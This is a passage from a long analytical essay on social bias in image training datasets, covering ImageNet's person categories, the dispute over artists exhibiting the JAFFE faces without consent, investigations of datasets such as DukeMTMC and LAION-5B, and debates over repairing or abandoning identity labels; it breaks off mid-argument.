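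Researchers continue to find bias. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) audits such models for stereotypes about health workers and gives two of them in its title. The first differs from the familiar stereotype of the white male surgeon, so testers who look only for familiar stereotypes may miss others. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examines pictures in which a person's sex is unclear.

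Methods have also improved. Unlike ImageNet Roulette, which used selfies, *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses pairs of pictures that differ only in the face. If the model's answer changes between the two, the clothes and the background can't be the reason.

Companies now add guardrails that make models decline certain requests, which complicates measuring bias. A model that refuses to guess who looks like a criminal may still associate certain appearances with crime and show that bias in another task. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem of testing models independently of their guardrails.

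Testing a model's answers can show that it is biased, but not which pictures or captions caused the bias. Girrbach and colleagues could look for the source only because LAION's data is public. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, so they can't tell whether a stereotype in one of them came from ImageNet, web captions or something else.

### The missing experiment

No controlled study appears to have isolated the effect of the person subtree on any deployed system, or even on a research model. The experiment would be fairly simple to design. A team would train the same network on three versions of ImageNet-21K:

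- the 2011 version, with all its categories for people;
- the 2011 version with every picture in the person subtree relabelled "person";
- the 2011 version without the 2,674 categories for people that the makers later removed.

The team would then adapt all three networks to the same tasks and compare their biases. The first two networks learn from identical pictures, so any difference between them would come from the category names. A difference between the second and third would be due mainly to the pictures. The team would also need a control with a million other pictures removed at random, in case having less data made a difference by itself.

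ImageNet's makers used a similar design in their face-blurring study, but they measured accuracy, not social bias. Steed and Caliskan suggested running their association tests on models trained on an updated ImageNet to find out how well such repairs work. Both versions of the dataset are available, so the obstacles are the cost of training and perhaps a lack of interest, now that most attention has moved to captioned data.

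To test a commercial product, outsiders would also need the company to tell them whether ImageNet-21K was in the training data and to provide a version trained without it. Until a company or a regulator makes that possible, the claim that ImageNet's insulting labels still affect the systems people use every day remains plausible but untested.

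## Were the artists accurate, and did they have a right to show the faces?

Crawford and Paglen misdescribed JAFFE, one of the datasets they exhibited, and showed the faces of women who had agreed only to scientific use of their pictures. Michael Lyons, a professor at Ritsumeikan University in Japan who helped create JAFFE, made both accusations. The evidence mostly supports him, though he overstates the first. Neither accusation changes the facts about ImageNet's categories, but the second raises a wider question about showing strangers' photographs in galleries.

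In *Excavating “Excavating AI”*, Lyons (2020) declares his interest as one of JAFFE's makers and says he sympathises with the artists' aims. He briefly managed a team in the US government's FERET face-recognition competition in 1995, disliked working on surveillance and soon left the field.

He accuses Crawford and Paglen of using the name "training set" for two different kinds of collection. Constructed datasets, such as JAFFE and FERET, contain photographs that researchers took for a study, usually with consent and terms of use. Scraped datasets, such as ImageNet, contain images that researchers collected in bulk from the internet, usually without the consent of the people shown. Anyone who wants to exhibit pictures from a constructed dataset can find out why they were taken and what the people in them agreed to, but scraped datasets usually have no such record.

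### How JAFFE was made

JAFFE stands for Japanese Female Facial Expression. Lyons and the psychologists Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba planned the dataset in 1996, and ten women from the psychology department at Kyushu University volunteered to pose. According to *“Excavating AI” Re-excavated* (Lyons, 2021), each woman faced the camera through a semi-reflective plastic sheet, in which she could see herself, and released the shutter by remote control. The researchers gave her the Japanese words for happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust and fear. She posed each expression three or four times, along with a neutral face, and nobody told her how to arrange her features. The public version has 213 of the 219 pictures because the researchers left out the rest by mistake.

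The group wanted to test a mathematical model of how people see expressions. Lyons, Akamatsu and colleagues, in *Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets*, the 1998 paper that introduced the pictures, compared two ways of measuring how alike two of them are:

1. **The model.** A program applied filters at points on a grid over the face. Each filter responds to stripes of one width and one direction, roughly as cells in the first stage of the visual cortex do. Three widths and six directions gave 18 numbers for each point, and the program compared these numbers between the two pictures.
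2. **The viewers.** Sixty-two Japanese women students rated the pictures from one to five for each of the six expressions, which gave every picture six average scores. The researchers then calculated the distance between pictures a and b:

distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₆ − b₆)²)

If the model was realistic, pictures that the viewers rated alike should have similar filter responses. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the pairs of pictures in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.57 for the model and 0.37 for a simpler measure based only on the positions of points on the face. Both figures leave out one woman, whose expressions the researchers found hard to interpret. The comparison didn't depend on which expression a woman had tried to pose.

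### What the essay got wrong

Crawford and Paglen used JAFFE to introduce their three-layer reading before they turned to ImageNet. They wrote that JAFFE's "intended purpose" was to help machine-learning systems recognise emotions in new pictures. They also listed beliefs they considered implicit in the dataset, including that there are six emotions plus a neutral state, and that a woman's expression has a fixed relationship to her true feelings.

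Lyons rejects the whole list. The pictures show posed expressions, and the researchers never claimed that the women felt those emotions. The six expressions were a standard set associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, and using them in an experiment doesn't imply that there are no others. The notes supplied with the pictures include a warning that the expressions are "never pure expressions of one emotion but always admixtures".

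The viewers' ratings support that warning. This table shows which word got the highest average rating for the pictures in which the women had tried to look afraid:

| Highest-rated word | Share of the fear pictures |
|---|---|
| Surprise | 31% |
| Disgust | 28% |
| Fear | 25% |
| Sadness | 16% |

Chance alone would have put fear first in about 17% of the pictures. Gyoba had predicted the poor result, because earlier studies had found that Japanese viewers do not reliably recognise posed fear. Across all six expressions, the highest-rated word matched the pose in 81% of the pictures. Lyons and other researchers later showed some of the pictures to Americans. In one case, 82% of the Japanese participants but 34% of the Americans recognised a pose as anger.

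JAFFE's makers therefore had evidence that viewers may not see the expression named on the label, and they distributed the ratings with the pictures. Crawford and Paglen wanted to make much the same point, but they presented JAFFE as an example of people assuming the opposite. The ratings can't show whether real feelings appear in the face, because the women were acting. Crawford and Paglen also call the expressions "performed".

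Lyons also complains about a Netflix documentary in which, by his account, Crawford said that the research had military origins and funding. The 1998 paper acknowledges a grant for pilot studies from a communication centre at the University of Southern California and mentions no military funder.

### How JAFFE became a training set

Lyons goes too far in calling it "pure fiction" that his group intended JAFFE as a training set. Researchers, including Lyons himself, used it for training almost immediately. The computer vision researcher Zhengyou Zhang, who visited Lyons's institute in 1997, suggested training a neural network on the pictures. Zhang, Lyons and colleagues reported in *Comparison Between Geometry-Based and Gabor-Wavelets-Based Facial Expression Recognition* (1998) that the network identified the intended expression 90.1% of the time. They published this at the same conference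 as the paper that introduced JAFFE.

Lyons and colleagues also anticipated such uses in that first paper, describing the automatic recognition of natural expressions as a necessary step towards better communication between people and computers. They concluded in the abstract that their method could be used to build a "facial expression classifier". In *Automatic classification of single facial images* (1999), Lyons, Budynek and Akamatsu tested a method for classifying faces by sex, "race" and expression. JAFFE's web page, *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Database*, lists that paper among its publications. The page also calls the women "models", a word that Lyons criticises Crawford and Paglen for using.

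Crawford and Paglen were therefore wrong about why the researchers took the photographs, but anyone who read the 1998 and 1999 papers quickly could have made the same mistake. Others repeated it, including McKim, who called JAFFE a training set in a review of the Milan exhibition.

Their criticism would have been much stronger if directed at the engineers who used JAFFE later. Lyons doubts that most of these engineers have thought much about the psychology of emotion. He noticed the problem while working with Zhang, who wanted to claim that the network recognised expressions better than people did. The viewers had agreed with the intended expression only 79.5% of the time, but nobody had told them what the women were trying to pose, while the network had trained on the labels and on other pictures of the same ten women. By 2007, Lyons was warning other researchers that classifying pictures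 by expression is not the same as recognising emotion.

He suggests better targets, such as Affectiva and Emotient, companies that grew out of research on facial expressions and sold software for detecting emotions. He also points out that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, whom Crawford and Paglen cite against Ekman, distributes a set of posed photographs labelled by emotion. Her set doesn't include graded ratings like JAFFE's.

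### What the women had agreed to

The ten women had agreed to let their pictures be used in non-commercial scientific research. The Milan exhibition displayed more than a hundred of the pictures for over five months, and "Making Faces" in Paris showed them as looping animations. Crawford and Paglen had not asked the women or told the dataset's makers. Lyons (2021), in *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist*, says he first heard of the Milan exhibition several weeks after it opened, when a Netflix producer asked for permission to show the pictures in a documentary. He refused, but the documentary showed them anyway.

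Visitors and journalists photographed the displays, and the women's faces spread across social media, magazines and video sites. Getty Images, a photo agency, offered a picture for sale in which one of the women was recognisable. Lyons writes that she was "shocked and dismayed" when he told her. He persuaded the agency to withdraw the picture after several days of emails and phone calls, but he couldn't get all the others removed.

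A JAFFE face was also the icon of the essay's website for about 11 months, so it appeared automatically when people shared the link on social media, including in a tweet by Crawford about the lack of consent in scraped datasets.

### The artists' defence

According to Lyons, the Fondazione Prada argued in a letter dated 6 August 2020 that the exhibitions were non-commercial scientific research. The published terms may have been less clear than Lyons suggests. The web page that calls the women "models" offers the pictures for "non-commercial research", without the word "scientific", though it sends readers elsewhere for access. The current terms, on the web page *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Dataset* (1997), expressly forbid showing the pictures in museums and galleries. But that page cites Lyons's 2021 article, so the ban may have been a response to the exhibitions.

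The defence is still weak. The foundation is a non-profit, but it charged for entry and sold a catalogue containing JAFFE pictures. "Making Faces" was part of a fashion company's event at a luxury restaurant. What the women understood when they agreed matters most, and somebody who volunteered for a psychology experiment in 1996 had no reason to expect these uses.

Crawford gave a different answer in an interview with Gaia Tedone. She said that anyone who saw their own face in the exhibition, or a face they knew, could have it removed. She called this "a freedom and a sense of agency that doesn't normally exist". Lyons replies that people have to give informed consent beforehand, and that IBM made a similar promise about Diversity in Faces. The offer was also of little use to people who didn't know they were in the exhibition, such as a woman in Japan whose face was on a wall in Milan.

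Lyons objected while the exhibition was open, writing to the artists in November 2019. By his account, he waited nearly two weeks for a vague reply from Paglen, and neither artist addressed his concerns in a later exchange. He then decided not to interfere, hoping it would be an isolated incident, and only discovered the Paris event the following July.

Paglen responded on 9 September 2021 in two tweets, which Lyons reproduces. He called Lyons a harasser and a phrenologist, and accused Lyons of preventing him from showing work and trying to shut down his publications. Lyons answers that he only asked the artists, galleries and publishers to stop using the pictures. Neither artist appears to have published a detailed reply to Lyons's charges, so most of what we know about the dispute comes from Lyons.

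### The correction of 2021

In March 2021, six months after Lyons's first critique, the Liverpool Biennial reprinted the essay. Crawford and Paglen had left the passage about JAFFE unchanged. The academic journal *AI & Society* published almost the same text that June. Lyons complained to its publisher, Springer Nature, which took the article offline for a time and investigated.

The journal then issued *Correction to: Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2021). The journal's editor-in-chief had removed the first figure "due to copyright and consent concerns", along with the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose. The notice gives no reason for deleting the sentence and does not describe it as false. It also mentions no change to the list of implicit beliefs, which Lyons considers just as inaccurate, so the journal acted only partly on his complaint about accuracy.

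The essay's own website still carried the deleted sentence in August 2026. Crawford and Paglen almost certainly knew of the objection by then, because there had been two critiques and a correction in their own names.

### Which charges affect the case against ImageNet

The mistakes about JAFFE do not weaken the main evidence against ImageNet, which is its list of category names. Lyons doesn't defend the names and calls some of them "bizarre and demeaning".

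The mistakes weaken the method. Crawford and Paglen inferred what JAFFE's makers believed from the way the labels were arranged, although the notes supplied with the pictures gave a different account. They similarly read a social belief into ImageNet's placement of "human body" under "natural object". A list of categories can show which labels a classifier trained on it can apply to people, but to find out what the makers believed, a critic has to read their documents or ask them. JAFFE is also a counterexample to the essay's claim that training sets in general rest on unexamined assumptions, because its makers had examined some of theirs in writing.

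If the artists applied a double standard on consent, that is a reason to criticise them, but ImageNet's makers had still used strangers' photographs without asking.

Lyons makes one further argument that does bear on ImageNet. Even if engineers and humanities scholars together repaired every faulty taxonomy, he argues, surveillance would still give the people watching power over the people they watch. He therefore thinks the essay's focus on categories misses the root of the problem. This is a good argument about facial recognition, and Crawford and Paglen partly agree with it. They write that IBM's more varied set of faces "simply serves to improve the efficiency of surveillance systems". Lyons's argument is less convincing for ImageNet's person subtree, where the insulting names were a large part of the problem.

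### Displaying strangers under insulting labels

Crawford and Paglen broke a promise to the JAFFE volunteers. They could not do the same to the people in ImageNet's photographs, who had not agreed to any terms, but they did not have these people's permission either. In their essay, they object to "the representational harm of classifying images of people without their consent or participation", yet their London exhibition showed photographs of people who had not consented, grouped under headings such as "debtor" and "alcoholic".

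A defender of the exhibition could say that it changed the meaning of the labels. ImageNet applied the word "alcoholic" to a man holding a beer, while Paglen displayed the word to show how unfair it was. Historians reproduce racist cartoons for the same reason. But the man is a real person, probably still alive, and the artist's intention protects him only partly. A neighbour who recognises him will see his face and the word together. A stranger might also be able to identify him, since Prabhu and Birhane used face-search websites to find the names of women in ImageNet.

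The exhibitions also showed the labels to more people, which would increase any harm that comes from people reading them. They taught the public about the categories, but nobody had asked the people in the photographs whether they accepted that risk.

Crawford and Paglen could have made much of their case without showing recognisable faces. They hid the faces in some of the ImageNet pictures on the essay's website, and a reader can still see that nothing in a photograph of a woman on a beach towel makes her a kleptomaniac. Hiding faces throughout the exhibitions, however, would have made it harder for visitors to notice that the categories "investor" and "convict" showed different kinds of people, and it would have spoiled a display about face recognition.

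Paglen's other works partly avoided the problem by using people who had chosen to take part. Most visitors to ImageNet Roulette uploaded pictures of themselves, which the site did not store. *Training Humans Not Machines* (Moravec, 2024) describes *Sight Machine*, a concert in which Paglen's studio ran computer vision programs on the Kronos Quartet as it played. The programs' guesses, including that one man was 70.33% female, appeared on a screen behind the musicians. Works like these can show how programs label willing participants, but not whose pictures researchers have already collected.

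Critics disagree about whether anything is wrong with this kind of art, and if so, what. Schäfer, in *This Person Does Exist*, defends "Dataset Art", which presents scientific collections as found objects, as a legitimate way to start a wider public discussion. He adds that artists who use data about people have responsibilities regarding privacy and consent. Moravec, who is more concerned with economics, argues that artists who criticise AI also depend on its techniques and on the culture industry, so their work partly affirms the system they criticise. Lyons similarly compares the exhibitions to technology companies that take people's data for free and turn it into a product.

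Moravec's argument applies to almost any critical art made with AI, so it doesn't help distinguish a careful exhibition from a careless one. Schäfer's argument is more helpful because under it artists may exhibit datasets but should consider the people shown. By that standard, the use of JAFFE is the hardest to defend, since the women had set limits that Crawford and Paglen could have looked up, and the dataset's makers could have forwarded a request to them. Asking everyone in thousands of ImageNet photographs would have been impossible, which is a reason to hide faces or show fewer of them. On a related problem, Crawford and Paglen call in their essay for ways to let researchers study withdrawn datasets without perpetuating harm, but leave this as "a topic for further work".

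## How else have artists and researchers exposed training data?

Other artists and researchers have traced datasets to the companies and armies that used them, built tools for browsing huge collections, asked visitors to do the labelling, and redrawn or rebuilt datasets by hand. Tracing had the clearest effects. In 2019 one investigation led Duke University to withdraw video of about 2,000 people on its campus, and Microsoft took down a collection of 10 million face pictures after the investigation became public. The other approaches taught audiences things that are hard to learn from a paper, but there is little sign they changed any dataset.

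### Following a dataset to its users

The artist Adam Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace ran MegaPixels, which Ars Electronica's *MegaPixels* describes as an independent art and research project on face datasets. Crawford and Paglen had looked inside datasets for their makers' assumptions. Harvey and LaPlace wanted to know where the pictures went afterwards. Harvey (2021), in *Origins and Endpoints*, explains the procedure:

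1. Collect the research papers that cite a dataset, which may number hundreds or thousands.
2. Read each one and keep it only if its authors must have downloaded the pictures. A passing mention doesn't count, and neither does using a model that somebody else trained on them.
3. Place each remaining paper on a map, using the employers its authors give.
4. Go through the list again to see what kinds of organisation appear.

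Because the second step is strict, the list is a minimum. It leaves out everyone who used a dataset without publishing anything, which probably includes many companies. The locations are approximate because an author may not have worked where their employer is based.

Their best-documented case is DukeMTMC. In March 2014, researchers at Duke University set up eight cameras on campus and filmed people walking between classes. They later published more than two million frames as a dataset for tracking people from one camera to the next. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reports that Harvey and LaPlace verified 143 citations from China, 47.8% of the total, and 57 from the United States. Harvey's page, *Duke MTMC Dataset*, lists papers from two Chinese military institutions and from SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision, companies linked to the surveillance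 of Uyghurs.

The list shows that these organisations used the footage in research, but not that any police camera runs on a model trained with it. Harvey also found papers connected with IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Homeland Security, and acknowledges that the technical reasons for using the data were the same in every country. The US Army had helped fund the original work.

Carlo Tomasi, the professor who supervised the project, wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition and had wanted to study how objects move in video. But other researchers turned some of the footage into QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset for recognising blurry faces. Like JAFFE, the footage served a purpose its makers had not intended. Reading the labels, as Crawford and Paglen did, would not have revealed this.

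### Why Duke and Microsoft withdrew their data

The Financial Times reported on these datasets in April 2019, using material from Harvey's investigation. According to a Duke spokesman quoted by The Duke Chronicle, media reports then prompted the university's ethics board to look into the study. The board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only on request. The researchers had filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Duke closed the website on 25 April, and Tomasi apologised to everyone who had been recorded. (Harvey dates the closure to May, and *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of research on datasets, to 2 June, but the April date comes from the university.)

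Duke named the press reports as the reason for its inquiry, but no such chain of events connects ImageNet Roulette with the changes to ImageNet. Duke's inquiry could also reach a clear verdict, because the researchers had broken a written agreement. One of them told the Financial Times that posters had warned people about the cameras and that nobody had asked to be left out, but the board had not approved filming there at all. The makers of a scraped dataset have usually made no such agreement, so an investigator has less to hold them to.

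Microsoft's scraped dataset MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, and a list of a million names for which other researchers could collect more pictures. In *Microsoft Celeb*, Harvey shows how loosely the company used the word "celebrity". The pictures included 798 journalists, and the longer list of names included critics of surveillance such as Trevor Paglen. Harvey published the journalists' names, so reporters could look themselves up.

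Microsoft removed the dataset's website that spring. Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down* quotes a statement in which the company said that the site was for academic purposes and that the employee who ran it had left. Stanford University withdrew Brainwash, a dataset made from a San Francisco café's livestream, and said that one of the authors had asked it to. Harvey credits his investigation with both removals. The timing makes that likely, but unlike Duke, neither organisation confirmed it.

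The removals did not stop people from using the data. By 10 June 2019, MS-Celeb-1M was on a file-sharing site, where people had downloaded it 44 times. Organisers of a face-recognition contest that October offered a 25-gigabyte version, and in November some of Microsoft's own researchers published a paper that used the dataset. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, called the removal of DukeMTMC "only a cosmetic response". It found 135 papers that had used DukeMTMC or datasets made from it. At least 116 of them used one of the derived datasets, some of which were still online.

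Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used it in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. But the four turned up through Google after a direct search of GitHub returned nothing, so the two counts may not be comparable.

In January 2021 Harvey and LaPlace turned the research into a search tool, Exposing.ai. HOLO's *Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace’s New Online Tool* (2021) reports that the tool let users of the photo-sharing site Flickr check whether their pictures were in any of twelve datasets, including MegaFace, which contained 3,311,471 Flickr photographs. It searched by username and photo number rather than by face recognition, so it could not help people whom someone else had photographed.

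### Browsing collections too large to look through

Tracing shows who used a dataset but reveals little about its contents, and the newest datasets are too large for anyone to look through. Crawford, who works on the Knowing Machines research project, calculated how long it would take to look at every picture for ten seconds without a break. The time for Caltech 101 is added for comparison.

| Dataset | Pictures | Viewing time |
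|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 (2003) | Under 10,000 | About a day |
| ImageNet (2010) | About 14 million | Four and a half years |
| LAION-5B (2022) | More than 5 billion | 1,584 years |
| CommonPool (2023) | 12.8 billion | About 4,000 years |

Crawford recalls that she and Paglen began in 2017 by scrolling through spreadsheets and thousands of pictures. For Knowing Machines, the data investigator Christo Buschek built see:set, which stores datasets in a common form and displays them as searchable galleries. Buschek says the team used it on ten datasets totaling 80 million entries, and also worked in ordinary spreadsheets because no single tool could do everything. He warns investigators to choose their questions before their tools.

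Nine essays came out of this work. In the one on ImageNet, Luccioni counts nine versions of the dataset, some by its makers and some by other researchers, and finds offensive categories still present in versions that people use for training. A visitor to an exhibition would not notice this, because a wall of pictures can show only one version at a time. The essay is short and gives no figures for how common the faults are. Luccioni and Crawford documented their findings more fully in an audit published in 2024.

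Buschek and the artist Jer Thorp then examined LAION-5B, a set of 5.8 billion captioned pictures. Their illustrated web essay *Models All The Way Down*, published in March 2024, concentrates on how a program chose the pictures. As with LAION-400M, the developers kept only the picture-caption pairs that CLIP rated as a match, which here meant a score above a threshold of 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the language.

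Sixteen per cent of the pairs in the dataset scored within 0.01 of the threshold. Raising the threshold by that much would have removed 937,489,831 pairs, about 66 times the number of pictures in ImageNet. Some crowding near the threshold is to be expected, because the developers kept only the highest-scoring pairs, but a small technical choice still determined whether all these pairs were included.

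CLIP's score depends on what a picture shows, so Buschek and Thorp go too far when they write that the content of the images "plays no role at all" in which ones stay in the dataset. But the score measures only whether the picture matches its caption, so an insulting caption can pass if it matches well enough. The pairs with the highest scores were mostly pictures of text whose captions repeated the same text.

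They also found that ImageNet had influenced the threshold. LAION's developers chose the threshold partly by training a model on a sample of the data and testing it on benchmarks such as ImageNet-1K. The 1,000 categories of the old competition therefore affected which pictures went into LAION's dataset, which has no categories of its own.

LAION's developers also released a set of pictures selected for beauty by a program that had learned from people's ratings. Some of the ratings came from a photography website whose 50 busiest reviewers had written more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe. Buschek and Thorp conclude that a few hobbyists have shaped what image generators treat as attractive. That is plausible, but their figures describe the website's reviewers in general, and LAION used ratings for only about 250,000 of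 the site's pictures.

A technical paper may mention the threshold only briefly, but Buschek and Thorp show readers what sits at the extremes of the scale. They published their data on GitHub so that others could check the counts. According to Dataharvest's *Investigating datasets to better understand AI* (2024), the German magazine Der Spiegel and the newsroom Paper Trail Media also took part in the investigation. LAION-5B had been offline since December 2023, when Stanford researchers reported images of child sexual abuse in it, so the investigation did not cause its withdrawal.

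### Asking visitors who looks normal

LAION's developers left the choosing to a program, while ImageNet's makers left it to paid workers. Mushon Zer-Aviv, a designer and media activist in Tel Aviv, gives the job to museum visitors. He made *The Normalizing Machine* (2018) with the software developers Dan Stavy and Eran Weissenstern. Machine Vision UiB's *The Normalizing Machine (Classifying Social Normalcy)* describes a visit:

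1. A camera photographs the visitor.
2. The visitor sees five pairs of photographs of earlier visitors and decides each time which person looks more normal.
3. In the last pair, one of the photographs shows the visitor.
4. The program crops the visitor's face, moves it to a second wall, divides it into eyes, nose and mouth, and matches the parts with historical categories for race and criminal tendency.

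ImageNet Roulette's visitors only received labels. Zer-Aviv's visitors first judge which of two people looks more normal, much as ImageNet's workers judged images, and then learn that a stranger will judge them next. The question presupposes that one of the two people looks more normal. Taking part can make visitors notice their own reliance on stereotypes, which reading a paper about annotators cannot do.

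An earlier version, which Zer-Aviv made with Yonatan Ben-Simhon in 2013, turned the choices into a ranking. In an interview in We Make Money Not Art's *The Turing Normalizing Machine*, Zer-Aviv compares it to Google's method of ranking web pages. A face moved up when someone chose it, and choices by highly ranked visitors counted for more. If an average visitor's choice were worth one point and a highly ranked visitor's two, five highly ranked visitors would have as much influence as ten average ones. If those five preferred people who looked like themselves, they would keep similar faces near the top, and the program would amplify the prejudice they had brought with them.

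Zer-Aviv said that this version had found no single model of normality. His most telling result was an anecdote from the first showing, at a science museum in Jerusalem. A religious Jewish woman there was bewildered at having to choose the most normal of four Palestinian children. He planned to analyse the collected choices and was looking for help, but no analysis seems to have appeared. The documented effects are all within the art world. Ars Electronica's *The Normalizing Machine* records an honorary mention, and Science Gallery Dublin commissioned an online version, Normalizi.ng.

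The online version gives each participant a normality score on a card modelled on Alphonse Bertillon's police records. This combines Bertillon's project with Galton's, although Zer-Aviv separates the two in his essay for the Goethe-Institut, *Images and Bias*. Galton admired Bertillon's methods after visiting his laboratory in 1893, but Bertillon was not convinced that the shape of a jaw made anyone "an evil-doer". Someone who knows only the card could easily blame Bertillon for Galton's idea.

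### Remaking a dataset by hand

Two artists have worked through the labelling themselves. One, who publishes as laurajul, drew 100 pictures from ImageNet-1K for *Drawing ImageNet*. A script chose 100 categories at random and one random picture from each. laurajul describes the results as sometimes absurd and sometimes charming. Fish often appear dead in the hands of proud men, and dogs often appear on leashes or at shows. One picture in the category for bird houses shows two people poking a stick into the entrance.

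The 100 pictures were chosen at random, so they can support a rough estimate, unlike Crawford and Paglen's most memorable examples, which the pair picked themselves. ImageNet's makers found faces in 17% of the pictures in ImageNet-1K, so about 17 of the 100 should contain one, and anything from 10 to 25 would be unsurprising. The sample is much too small to describe any one category, since it has at most one picture from each.

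The project's written claims are less reliable than its method. According to its page, nearly half of ImageNet's animal categories are dog breeds, but ImageNet-1K has 118 kinds of dog and 269 categories for wild animals, so the true share is below a third. The page also repeats the story that ImageNet's makers removed the pictures of people within days of ImageNet Roulette's launch. The project gives its audience a slow look at pictures that engineers seldom examine one by one. It has had no documented effect on the dataset or its users.

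Anna Ridler made her own dataset for *Myriad (Tulips)*, a 2018 installation that fills more than 50 square metres of wall. Over three months in the Netherlands, she photographed about 10,000 tulips, stopping when the season ended, and labelled each by hand with its colour, stripes and stage of opening. She contrasts this with ImageNet, which by her count has only about 1,000 tulips, found and labelled by strangers. She later used the photographs to train the program behind two video works, both called *Mosaic Virus*.

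Visitors can see how much work even a small dataset takes, and they can disagree with its labels. Ridler often could not decide whether a tulip was white or pale pink, or whether a bud had begun to open. She adds that if flowers are this hard to categorize, gender and identity must be far harder.

Her comparison is useful, but it combines two different problems. A pale tulip is hard to label because white shades into pink, although anyone can see the colour. A finer colour scale would help with that, but not with a label like "kleptomaniac", because a photograph can't show whether someone is one.

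Ridler doesn't present her dataset as neutral. She chose each photograph to get the results she wanted, and writes that any errors are "mine and mine alone". Nobody could take that responsibility for a picture approved by several anonymous workers. However, one person could not label 14 million pictures this way. The method's documented effect is on museums. The V&A in London holds 600 of the prints under the title *Selected photographs from 'Myriad (Tulips)'*. Ridler gave them to the museum, and they entered its collection in 2025.

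Ridler later reversed the experiment in *Synthetic Iris Dataset* (2023). She gave computer vision programs 150 artificially generated pictures of irises and charted the programs' responses by hand. The number matches the 150 irises in a dataset that Ronald Fisher, a statistician and eugenicist, published in 1936 and that students still use.

### Exhibitions of 2025 and 2026

Museums still exhibit ImageNet's categories for people. Paglen's *Faces of ImageNet* (2022), an installation that labels visitors live, appeared in a 2025 exhibition at the Jeu de Paume in Paris, which The Art Newspaper covered in *Jeu de Paume survey artists working with artificial intelligence* (2025). It also appeared in *The World Through AI* (2026) at Schirn Kunsthalle Frankfurt. Visitors there were labeled with categories that ImageNet's makers had largely deleted five years earlier, so the installation is better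 understood as history than as a test of current software.

Other recent works deal with image generators. "Data Dreams", at the Museum of Contemporary Art in Sydney in 2025–26, featured ten artists, including Crawford and Hito Steyerl. UTS's *How does AI impact the way we understand our own dreaming* (2025) summarises Steyerl's argument that generators produce "mean images", or statistical averages of their training data. The phrase recalls Galton's layered portraits. Generators don't literally average photographs, but the phrase suits the conventional faces and scenes they tend to produce.

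In *Data Dreams*, a review of the Sydney exhibition, Howard observes that many of the artists themselves scrape personal data or reuse vast datasets that nobody can inspect. Lyons's objection about JAFFE therefore also applies to artists other than Crawford and Paglen.

According to e-flux's *Imaging After Photography*, Nouf Aljowaysir used software to cut the people out of old portraits from the Getty Museum's archives and photographs of Saudi Arabia by the English explorer Gertrude Bell. She then used the altered pictures as training data for *Ancestral Seeds* (2025), in which ghostly shapes appear among grey ripples. Viewers can easily see that people have been removed from the dataset, whereas users of the 2021 version of ImageNet can't tell from the remaining pictures that a million others are gone.

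### Evidence and experience

A project yields evidence if someone who distrusts its makers could check its claims and find them wrong. Harvey's claims about DukeMTMC meet this standard because he names the papers, and a sceptic can read them to see whether they used the footage. Buschek and Thorp's count of 937 million pairs also meets it, since anyone with LAION's list of scores can repeat the count. Neither result depends on the reader's reaction or on trust in the investigators.

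*The Normalizing Machine* fails the test, although it collects more data than most artworks. Zer-Aviv would have to publish visitors' choices, along with the pairs each visitor saw, to turn them into evidence. Researchers could then check whether visitors in Jerusalem agreed about who looks normal with visitors in Winterthur, the Swiss city where a photography museum showed the work in 2019. Until then, visitors leave convinced that they have been prejudiced but cannot tell whether other people were too.

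*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, began as a master's thesis and grew into a documentary and educational project. *Computer vision in tactical AI art*, a 2024 survey, reports that they tested companies' face-analysis software on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software made significantly more mistakes on women with darker skin, and the survey credits the findings with influencing American policymakers and the AI industry. Buolamwini and Gebru published the dataset, so a company that disputed the result could run its own software on the same faces.

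## Can better categories solve the problem?

Better categories can remove insults and some false claims, but they can't make a photograph show what isn't visible in it. People who accept this still disagree about what to do. ImageNet's makers want to fix the categories. Luccioni and Crawford think nobody should label a person's identity from a picture. Teams at Meta and Sony AI have paid people to appear in datasets and describe themselves. Crawford and Paglen warn that deleting old datasets hides evidence. European law bans some uses of such categories but mostly doesn't regulate the datasets themselves.

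### Repairing the list

The argument for repairing the categories is practical. Engineers will go on training models on large datasets, and a classifier can't return a slur that is no longer on its list. They can delete a slur without first settling what identity is. Yang and colleagues add that research loses little from the filtering. After both rounds, 139 categories for people still had at least 100 pictures each. PASCAL VOC has only 20 categories in total, and COCO, a popular dataset of everyday scenes, has 80.

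They also argue that engineers can't correct only the training program and leave the dataset as it is. A program learns less about people who seldom appear in its examples. Most methods of correcting this need a record of which group each person belongs to, and engineers would have to add that record to the dataset.

Balancing the pictures means choosing target proportions, which can't be determined from the data alone. For example, half the pictures of programmers could show women, or the share could match the census. Equal numbers suit an engineer who wants similar error rates for both sexes, while matching the census represents the profession more accurately. Yang and colleagues leave the choice to the user. They considered adding new pictures to balance the categories, but doubted it would help much because search engines would return the same skewed results as before.

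They also raise the best objection to their own approach, which is that a "safe" label may still be unethical to infer from a photograph. In their 2019 post, they add that each use of such labels needs its own ethical judgement. But a dataset's makers publish it before they know how it will be used. The students who reviewed ImageNet's list could judge whether "swimmer" is rude, but they could not know whether somebody would later use the label to watch for accidents in a pool or to record how often a particular woman goes there. Filtering the words therefore leaves the ethical judgement of each use to the dataset's users, or to a law that governs them.

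### Refusing to label identity

Luccioni and Crawford object to the labelling itself. They call it "automated essentialism", citing earlier research by Scheuerman and colleagues. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

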